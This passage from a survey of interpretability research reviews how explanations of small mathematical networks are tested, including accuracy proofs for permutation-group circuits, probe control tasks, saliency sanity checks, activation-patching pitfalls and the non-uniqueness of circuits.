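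The rule also explains the results of two of the interventions. The differences add up to zero, so the positive ones add up to half the total of the absolute values. Using absolute values therefore doubles every penalty, and reversing both signs changes nothing.

The account also explains why, as Chughtai and colleagues had found, networks learn the standard representation more often than another four-dimensional one, which multiplies each standard matrix by the permutation's sign. A circuit needs a set of vectors that the matrices permute among themselves, and one neuron for each ordered pair of these vectors. The smallest such set has 5 vectors for the standard representation and 10 for the other, so the circuits need at least 25 and 100 neurons respectively.

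### Turning an account into a proof

To judge the accounts, Wu and colleagues wrote programs that take a network's weights and an account of the network, and return an accuracy that the network is certain to reach. Each program has four steps:

1. Build an idealized network that follows the account exactly.
2. Find its margin M, the smallest lead of the right answer's logit over any other.
3. For each pair (x, y), compute a limit L(x, y) on how much the real network's logits can reduce that lead.
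4. Count the pairs for which M is larger than L(x, y).

The right answer must win on each counted pair, so

accuracy ≥ (number of pairs with M > L(x, y)) / (number of all pairs).

For example, if M is 10 and the differences between the two networks can reduce the lead by at most 7, the right answer still leads by at least 3. A false account can't inflate the bound, because it produces an idealized network far from the real one, which makes L large.

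Trying every input also gives a proof, and a perfect bound, without any understanding of the network, so an account is useful here only if it reduces the computation needed. In Wu and colleagues' account, the penalty depends only on x⁻¹zy⁻¹, so the margin is the same for all 14,400 pairs and the program can find it by running the idealized network once. The limits L come from comparing the two sets of weights. The running time grows like m|G|² for m neurons and a group of size |G|, compared with m|G|³ for trying every input.

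A vague account gives a poor bound because the program must use the worst case for anything the account doesn't specify. The coset account specifies when a neuron's input is zero, but not how large it is otherwise. If the nonzero input is close to zero for many pairs, the network may fail on them.

| Method, on 100 S₅ networks | Average proven accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Trying every input | 100% | 2.20 s |
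| Wu and colleagues' account | 50.4% | 0.75 s |
| Coset account | 0% | not given |

The average of 50.4 percent combines two groups of networks. The new account allowed a proof of at least 95 percent accuracy for 45 of the 100 networks, but of nothing for roughly half. Wu and colleagues found that the account doesn't hold in another 45 networks, either because the neurons use different values v or because some pairs have no neuron. The average bound for the other 55 was 91.7 percent.

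All 100 networks answer every input correctly, so their accuracy did not reveal that nearly half of them depart from the account. Wu and colleagues found the discrepancies through the failed proofs. A good bound is also stronger evidence than matching outputs, because the program compares the weights themselves.

The coset account's score of 0 percent doesn't refute it, because the score depends on choices about the idealized network and the worst-case assumptions, and Wu and colleagues concede that some of their choices may have been too pessimistic. Chughtai and colleagues' account received no score because it doesn't specify what the neurons do. The results therefore rank the new account above the coset account but don't rank the two original rivals against each other. The times exclude the work of finding the new account, which included running a fragile clustering step repeatedly and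 keeping the best result. The new account did worse on another group, A₅ (the even permutations of five objects), where it failed to describe 78 percent of the networks.

### Later work on the same circuits

*Sequential Group Composition* (2026) credits Wu and colleagues with unifying the two accounts. It also reaches essentially their main claim differently, by analyzing longer products and other types of neuron. Like *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026), it studies how the representations emerge during training, which the earlier papers mostly observed but did not derive.

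*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) complicates the comparison with addition modulo 53. It argues that networks trained on modular addition use approximate cosets, which links them to the permutation networks. Modulo 12, a wave that repeats every four steps has the same value at 0, 4 and 8, which form a subgroup. Modulo 53, the wave with 13 cycles has nearly the same value at 0, 4 and 8, although they don't form a subgroup. If the argument is right, a looser coset account could hold in both groups, and the interventions may have had similar effects because the mechanisms are similar. The interventions would still not distinguish exact cosets from approximate ones.

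### Testing for commutativity, identity and subgroups

Reverse-engineering a network takes a lot of work. In *Can Neural Networks Learn Small Algebraic Worlds?*, Kvinge, Aguilar and colleagues (2026) asked whether simpler tests could detect group structure that was not in the labels. They trained transformers and feed-forward networks on cyclic groups (addition modulo n), symmetric groups and dihedral groups (the rotations and reflections of a regular polygon).

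| Structure | Test | Detected? |
|---|---|---|
| Commutativity | Do (a, b) and (b, a) get the same answer more often than other pairs with equal products? | Yes |
| Commutativity | Do they agree when a never appeared in training? | Yes, more often than independent guesses |
| Commutativity | Are their activations more alike than those of other pairs with equal products? | Yes |
| Identity | Is accuracy higher when one input is the identity? | No |
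| Identity | Does the network answer a for (a, identity) when a never appeared in training? | No |
| Subgroups | Is accuracy different within a subgroup? | No |
| Subgroups | Can a linear probe tell whether both inputs are in the subgroup? | Yes, in some runs |

Kvinge and colleagues consider each commutativity test weak evidence on its own. They note that a transformer is well suited to commutativity because it represents an element almost the same way in either position. They tested for commutativity only in cyclic groups, so the transformer's design might account for part of the result. A good control would be the dihedral group of a 50-sided polygon, on which they also trained networks. It has 100 elements, like one of their cyclic groups, but many of its pairs don't commute. If (a, b) and (b, a) had unusually similar activations there too, the similarity would have little to do with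 commutativity.

The two negative results for the identity have simple explanations. In Wu and colleagues' account, the right answer leads by the same margin for every pair, so a network that fits the account should do no better on pairs with the identity. The test with unseen elements may be impossible to pass, because each element enters the network as a separate symbol with its own weights. If a symbol never appears as an input, training can't link it to the matching output, so even a network that copies every other element perfectly would fail.

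For subgroups, Kvinge and colleagues used a control that many probing studies lack. They trained a second probe to recognize a random subset of the group, the same size as the subgroup. The probes for real subgroups were generally much more accurate, especially in later layers, so the activations reflect group structure, not just the identity of each input. As with any probe, this doesn't show that the network uses the subgroup.

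The probe results also varied widely between runs with identical settings. Some networks multiplied accurately even though a probe could barely find the subgroup. Among transformers trained on S₅, probes could detect the subgroup of even permutations in those that took more than 100 passes through the data to converge, but not in those that took 20 to 50. Kvinge and colleagues suspect that slower training leads to cleaner solutions. They recommend training many networks before drawing mathematical conclusions from one.

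The networks may vary partly because they learn different representations. Chughtai and colleagues had already found that networks with the same design and data learn different sets of representations. The sign representation separates even permutations from odd ones, so if a network has learned it, a probe should find the even permutations easily. Comparing each network's representations with its probe accuracy would test this explanation. Predicting which representations a given run will learn is harder, and Levine lists it as an open problem.

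## Controls that separate an explanation from a correlate

The group networks were small enough for researchers to compare an explanation with the weights. This isn't practical for most networks, so the evidence has to come from tests that take less work, each of which catches a particular mistake. Much of the best work on these mistakes used image and language models, but the mistakes can happen with any network. Researchers would normally start with the data and look inside the network later.

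### Fresh objects and simple baselines

PATTERN is a benchmark for networks that process graphs. A generator plants a small graph, the pattern, in a larger one, and the network must say which nodes belong to the pattern. In *PATTERN Can Be Solved from Memory*, Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi (2026) point out that the generator drew only 100 patterns and used the same ones in the training and test graphs. They wrote a program that copies the patterns from the training labels and searches for them in each test graph. Labelling every node the same way scores 50 percent on the official test. The program scored 96.6 percent, more than any published network, but only 50.6 percent on graphs with new patterns.

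A successful lookup doesn't show that the networks memorized anything, as the elliptic curve traces illustrated. So Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi retrained five published networks and also tested them on new patterns. The two best on the official test, with 90.4 and 90.7 percent, scored lowest on the new patterns, with 81.9 and 82.4. Logistic regression on simple counts of each node's neighbourhood beat all five networks on the new patterns, with 86.3 percent. They also established the cause for one network. When every training graph contained a new pattern, that network lost its advantage over a predictor that uses no information about particular patterns.

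Mathematicians can usually generate new objects, so this control takes little effort. Comparisons with a baseline should count only accuracy above chance, but the published shortcut index for knots does not do this.

### Attribution with random weights

An attribution method can produce a convincing picture that has little to do with the network. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* by replacing a trained image classifier's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down. An attribution that depends on what the network learned should change. Plain saliency changed, but guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative derivatives on the way back through the network, gave almost the same picture throughout. An edge detector, which uses no network, produces similar pictures.

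Adebayo and colleagues also tested scores that multiply each derivative by its input. As they randomized the network's weights, the signs of these scores soon became unrelated to the original ones, but the ranking by size stayed similar because large inputs tend to get large scores whatever the weights are. The relevance propagation used on knot volumes reduces to this product in networks without biases, so its rankings need the same check.

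Passing the test is weak evidence. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the outcome depends on the data, because guided backpropagation passed too on the tasks designed for that paper. A ranking can also be wrong even if it changes with the weights.

### Removing the top features

One can test an attribution by removing the features with the highest scores and seeing whether accuracy falls, but it may fall merely because the altered inputs look unfamiliar to the network. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* by replacing a random 90 percent of the pixels in each photograph with a constant. A classifier's accuracy fell from 76.7 to 0.5 percent, but a new classifier trained on the altered photographs reached 63.5 percent. Most of the fall therefore came from the unfamiliar images,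 since the remaining pixels still held most of the information. Deleting arrows from quivers without retraining the network carries the same risk.

One control is to remove the inputs an attribution method ranks highest from both the training and test data, retrain the network from scratch, and compare the fall in accuracy with the fall after removing random inputs. Plain saliency, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients did no better than the random ranking. Two methods that combine many noisy estimates did much better.

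Retraining replaces one problem with another, because the new network may use information that the old one ignored. In the duplicated-feature example, a correct attribution to x₁ would fail the test because the retrained network can use x₂. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until every redundant copy is gone, so they remove inputs in stages. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) adds that the benchmark favours blurry attributions.

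When a theorem links several inputs, it makes more sense to score and remove them as a group. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that separate scores for each feature can fail on very simple functions with just one group of correlated features, while group scores can succeed.

### What attribution scores cannot decide

Some failures have nothing to do with redundancy. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a limit for methods with two properties. A method is complete if the scores for an input x always add up to

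f(x) − average of f over a baseline distribution.

An attribution method is linear if, whenever f is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function. Integrated gradients and SHAP, another widely used method, have both properties.

Suppose that a user wants to tell from the scores which of two behaviours a model has when feature j varies by up to δ around its value in x. The output might rise with the feature, for instance, or fall. The theorem has two conditions:

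- The feature can vary continuously over an interval wider than this neighbourhood, and the baseline gives some probability to values in the interval but outside the neighbourhood.
- The class of possible models includes every function that has either behaviour inside the neighbourhood and continues outside it in two linear pieces. Neural networks of moderate size satisfy this.

Then for any rule that turns the scores into a verdict,

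(worst-case chance of a correct verdict for the first behaviour) + (the same for the second) ≤ 1.

Tossing a coin also achieves 1.

An example with a single feature shows why. Let the baseline be uniform between −1 and 1 and the input be x = 0.5. Consider two models, f(x) = x and g(x), which equals 1 + 3x for negative x and 1 − x otherwise. Both have the value 0.5 at the input and an average of 0 over the baseline, so any complete method gives both a score of 0.5, even though f is rising at x = 0.5 and g is falling. The score depends on the model's output far from the input, where a flexible model can take any values.

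This theorem describes the worst case, and a user who knows more about the model may do better. Still, Bilodeau and colleagues found that SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing on real networks and datasets. The theorem doesn't cover the plain derivative, which most of the mathematical studies used and which gives the correct answer if the neighbourhood is small enough. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend varying the feature, running the model many times and looking at the outputs.

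### Probes and control tasks

A probe's accuracy means little until one knows how well the probe could do without the network's help. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that read a word's part of speech from a language model's activations. For comparison, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. The labels have no linguistic meaning, so a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorizing its label. They define

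selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Part of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The second probe's high score is weak evidence about the language model, since the probe can memorize almost anything. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on the model's first layer than on its second, but more selective on the second.

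The result depends on how the control is built. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but always has the same label in the control, which makes the control an artificial memorization task. A better control preserves whatever easy pattern the probe might exploit. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether patching in a hidden state from a chain of reasoning will succeed. Success is more common early in the chain, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One of the paper's controls shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes beat it, by an average of 0.28 AUROC for one language model and 0.26 for another.

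For braid words, the equivalent would be to give each knot a random label that all its words share. If a probe learns those labels as easily as a real invariant, the layer identifies individual knots and encodes the invariant no more directly than the random labels.

A control task does not compare the trained network with the same network before training. This comparison is needed because a network can group inputs by a property without any training, as the untrained transformer did when it grouped braid words by knot. The evidence for learning is how much better a probe does on the trained network than on the untrained one.

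### Information that a network ignores

Even a selective probe on a trained network may find something that the network never uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) shows this in image networks that count objects. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the positions that cover the objects, but patching those positions did not change the answer. Patching them in the middle layers did change it, even though probes could recover little about the count there, so a researcher who relied on probes would have picked the wrong layer.

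The same gap appears within a single layer. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) splits a language model's activations into many features and ranks them twice, by their weight in a probe and by their effect on the model's choice between "true" and "false". Interventions on the top features from each ranking, with random features as a control, suggested that many of the probe's features don't drive the choice. Features near the top of both rankings affected both the probe and the choice. The control matters because almost any large enough disturbance changes a network's answer.

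### Patches that create their own pathway

An intervention meant to test one feature should use two inputs that differ only in that feature. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, used such pairs with the language model GPT-2 Small. One sentence begins "Then, Mary and John went to the store" and continues "John gave a book to", and the correct completion is "Mary". The other sentence swaps the first two names and is otherwise identical. Conjugate triples of partitions and unknots with balanced coils would be mathematical counterparts.

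Matched inputs are not enough if the patch changes only part of a layer's activation. Makelov and colleagues illustrate this problem using a network that returns its input. It maps x to three hidden values, h = (x, 0, x), and outputs 2h₂ + h₃. The value h₁ is disconnected because it varies with x but never affects the output, and h₂ is dormant because it could affect the output but is always 0. The output therefore comes entirely from h₃.

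Now suppose that a researcher patches the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 3:

1. The hidden values are (5, 0, 5) in the first run and (3, 0, 3) in the second.
2. Their components along the direction are 5/√2 and 3/√2, which differ by √2.
3. Adding √2 times the direction to (3, 0, 3) gives (4, 1, 3).
4. The output is 2 · 1 + 3 = 5.

The normalised patching effect is 1, a perfect score, although the direction doesn't include h₃. The patch used variation in the disconnected value to activate the dormant one, and the state (4, 1, 3) never occurs in a normal run. Makelov and colleagues concede that in such a small network the labels depend on the choice of coordinates, because rotating the hidden values can swap their roles. In a real network, such a rotation would have to mix activations from different components.

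In GPT-2 Small, they used gradient descent to find the direction with the largest effect in a feed-forward layer that earlier work had found to contribute little to this task. They did the same in the residual stream, the running total that all layers read from and add to. They then measured what percentage of the logit difference between the two names each patch removed. At 100 percent, the model has no preference on average, and above that it tends to prefer the wrong name.

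| What the patch replaced | Logit difference removed | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole feed-forward layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Best direction in that layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Best direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

One direction in the feed-forward layer appeared to have a much larger effect than the whole layer. Removing the direction's disconnected part, which by definition can't affect the output, eliminated most of that effect. The direction in the residual stream kept nearly all of its effect under the same check, so it passes.

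*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) generalises the worry by showing that many common interventions push activations outside their normal range, which is sometimes harmless and sometimes triggers behaviour that is otherwise dormant. It offers a partial remedy but no general test for the harmful cases. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) points out that such a test is hard to develop partly because nobody knows which interventions in a real network succeed for the right reason. Small mathematical networks are easier to check. The permutation networks have so few possible inputs that a researcher can list every state that normally occurs and compare the patched states with the list.

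### Relying on a component and needing it

If a sound intervention removes a component and the network fails, the trained network relies on that component. This doesn't show that the task requires it, because another network might do equally well without it. Grover and Bourgerie (2026) separate these two claims in *Do Sheaf Neural Networks Use Holonomy?*. Their networks count the triangles in a graph by passing vectors of two numbers along the edges, and each edge rotates the vector by a learned angle. A vector that travels around a triangle may come back rotated, and the angle of that rotation is the triangle's twist. In a simplified linear version of the network, the signal that returns to a corner after three steps is multiplied by 2cos(twist), so the design offers a possible way to detect triangles.

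Training did produce twist. The average rose from 0.02 radians with 30 training graphs to 0.78 with 3,000. To find out whether the trained networks depended on the rotations, Grover and Bourgerie froze all the other weights and replaced the rotations in three ways. With 1,000 training graphs, the mean squared error rose by

- 1.53 when the new rotations cancelled around every loop;
- 1.67 when they shuffled the learned rotations among the edges;
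- 1.96 when they removed the rotations.

On this scale, always guessing the average gives an error of about 1, so the networks clearly relied on their rotations.

The task doesn't require rotations. Networks trained from the start without them reached an error of 0.18 with 3,000 graphs and could outperform networks with learned rotations. Linear regression on the numbers of neighbours reached an error of 0.05 with 30 graphs. The interventions also don't isolate the effect of twist, because making the rotations cancel around loops changes them on individual edges too. Networks with more twist didn't count better, and on graphs where every node has six neighbours, networks acquired twist without learning to count.

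Many conclusions in the mathematical cases come from retraining, so they are evidence about what the task requires, not about what the original network relied on.

### Scaling, sample size and noise

A rule that computes a property should give the same answer after any change that preserves the property, as in the deformation test for knots. Thomas and Bani-Yaghoub (2026) combined such a test with two others in *On the Limits of Interpretable Machine Learning in Quintic Root Classification*. They trained networks to predict whether a polynomial of degree five has one, three or five real roots. No general formula gives the roots of such polynomials in radicals, but the real ones are easy to count with a method that Charles-François Sturm found in the nineteenth century.

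Networks given only the coefficients reached 84.3 percent balanced accuracy (the average over the three classes), while decision trees reached 59.9 percent. Adding a feature called Crit8 raised the trees to 84.2 percent. Crit8 is the number of times the polynomial's value changes sign between successive points where its derivative is zero, taken from left to right. The resulting rule predicts one real root for no sign changes, three for one, and five for two or more.

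Thomas and Bani-Yaghoub then trained a network on the coefficients and 63 engineered features, including Crit8, and trained a decision tree to imitate it. The tree agreed with the network on 98.9 percent of test polynomials, and Crit8 accounted for 97.5 percent of total SHAP importance. These results don't explain the network trained on coefficients alone, which never received Crit8 as an input. Thomas and Bani-Yaghoub suggest that this network may have learned something similar, but they didn't examine its internal activations.

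Crit8 is also a shortcut. The polynomial 3x⁵ − 25x³ + 60x has critical points at −2, −1, 1 and 2, with values −16, −38, 38 and 16. These values change sign once, so the rule predicts three real roots, but the only real root is 0. The exact count also needs the signs at the two ends. If the leading coefficient is positive and there are no repeated roots, adding a minus before the list of signs and a plus after it makes the number of sign changes equal the number of real roots. (The example and the correction are new.) Trees with the Sturm features scored only 62.1 percent, which suggests a programming error, because Sturm's method gives the number of real roots as the difference between two counts and the features included both.

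The stress tests compared networks trained on coefficients with trees that received the right invariants:

| Test | Networks | Trees with the invariants |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficients up to ten times larger (degree 4) | Fell from 95.4% to 83.1% | Stayed at 100% |
| Examples needed for high accuracy | Thousands | 50 to 100 |
| Random noise in the coefficients (degree 4) | Fell to about 72% | Fell to about 72% |

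The first test is the most informative, because an exact rule would not have failed on larger coefficients. However, it also changes the mix of polynomials, because the leading coefficient stays at 1 while the others grow. A cleaner version would compare the network's answers for p(x) and p(tx)/t⁵ for some t > 0, which have different coefficients but the same number of real roots. If the two answers differed, at least one would be wrong. The trees' perfect score adds little, since they only had to apply a threshold to an input that already contained the answer.

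Needing thousands of examples is weaker evidence, because it concerns how the network learned rather than what it learned. The network that adds modulo 113 trained for a long time before it generalised, but it ended up with a nearly exact algorithm. The noise test can't distinguish between the two accounts because, as Thomas and Bani-Yaghoub explain, noise changes the true number of roots, so even a perfect rule would not always match the original labels.

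### Several explanations of the same network

More than one account may remain after all these tests. The rival weightings for a neuron in the elliptic curve network were a small example. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) searched exhaustively for other examples in networks small enough to allow it. One network had two hidden layers of three units and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

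The researchers first searched for circuits, meaning parts of the network that still compute XOR after the rest has been cut away. They found 85, with an average of 536 consistent ways to read each circuit's units as logic gates. They also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for units that could hold the algorithms' intermediate values. Both algorithms had placements that perfectly predicted the effect of every intervention, with 159 across the two. With five units in each hidden layer, the median number of readings reached 910,000.

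These numbers exaggerate the problem for mathematical properties, for two reasons. First, XOR has only four inputs, so an explanation has few chances to fail. When Méloux and colleagues trained one network to compute several functions at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four functions. Second, their search looks for circuits that would be enough on their own, and a network can contain many such circuits even if the complete network works in only one way.

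A stricter standard is to prove that a circuit matches the network. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, do this for image classifiers. If f is the complete network and f_C the circuit, with everything outside it fixed, they require

‖f_C(z) − f(z)‖ ≤ δ for every input z within a distance ε of the chosen examples.

Network verification software runs the network and a copy of the circuit side by side to check that they agree across a whole continuous region of inputs. A second guarantee is that they still agree when activations outside the circuit take any value they reach on such a region. Circuits chosen by the usual method, testing sample inputs, stopped agreeing with the network under tiny perturbations.

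Their guarantees still don't make a circuit unique. In their example, six units compute x₂, x₁, x₁, x₁ ⊕ x₂, x₁ ⊕ x₂ and 0, where ⊕ is XOR, and the output is the XOR of all six. Equal terms cancel, so the network outputs x₂. The first unit alone gives the same output for every input. So do the second and fourth together, because x₁ ⊕ (x₁ ⊕ x₂) = x₂, though neither is enough alone. These two circuits have no unit in common. The smaller one is easier to describe, but the network uses all six units.

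Sometimes the kind of explanation a researcher wants doesn't exist. An explanation is sufficient if it selects part of an input that guarantees the answer for every input containing that part. Weinbauer, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations*, prove that every input to a classifier has a sufficient explanation exactly when no input is contained in another with a different answer. Nine of the ten datasets they examined break this condition. If all inputs are the same size, sufficient explanations always exist, but the only one may be the entire input.

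Their theorem applies directly to quivers. Adding a vertex at the unforked end of the standard type D diagram can turn it into the type D̃ diagram, so neither the whole type D diagram nor any part of it can guarantee the answer "type D" in every larger quiver. An attribution that highlights the fork may correctly describe what the network uses, but the fork can't be a sufficient explanation, even for a perfect classifier.

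### Can a finite set of tests be enough?

One might object that these controls can never establish a mechanism, because infinitely many functions pass any finite set of tests. More tests would rule out some of these functions but still leave infinitely many. The XOR network had thousands of explanations even though Méloux and colleagues could test all four of its inputs.

Claims about a network's answers can be settled completely when the property has bounded size, because the number of possible inputs is then often finite and a proof can cover all of them without running each one, as the accuracy bounds for group networks did. The objection about certainty still applies to claims about the network's internal steps, which can't be settled in the same way, but a test of those claims is useful if it rules out a plausible alternative. The test on fresh patterns ruled out the idea that the best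 graph networks had learned a general search method, and that result holds whatever the networks do instead.

Méloux and colleagues add that uniqueness may not matter if an explanation only has to predict and control the network. The developers of the search method that Makelov and colleagues criticised defended it on those grounds. That may be enough for a mathematician who wants a hint towards a theorem, but it isn't enough to show that a network computes a particular invariant. That claim is about the network's steps, and whoever makes it should name the results that would refute it.

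| Control | Question answered | Result that would refute the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup table and fresh objects | Has the network learned more than its training answers? | Its advantage over simple baselines disappears on fresh objects |
| Random weights | Does the attribution depend on what the network learned? | The ranking stays the same |
| Removing top features and retraining | Do these features hold information that the others lack? | Accuracy falls no further than after removing random features |
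| Varying one feature over a range | Does the output respond to it there? | The output stays the same |
| Control task and untrained network | Did training make the quantity easy to read? | The probe does as well on random labels or random weights |
| Patching between matched inputs | Does the network use the feature? | The effect is no larger than for a random change of the same size |
| Removing the disconnected part of a patch | Does the patch act through a normal pathway? | Most of the effect disappears |
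| Training without the component | Does the task need the component? | The new network does as well |
| Changes that preserve the property | Does the network compute the property? | Its answer changes |
| Comparison with rival rules | Does the evidence favour this rule? | A rival predicts the network's answers and errors better |
| Proof or exhaustive check | Does the account hold for every input in the stated range? | The account and the network disagree on one of them |
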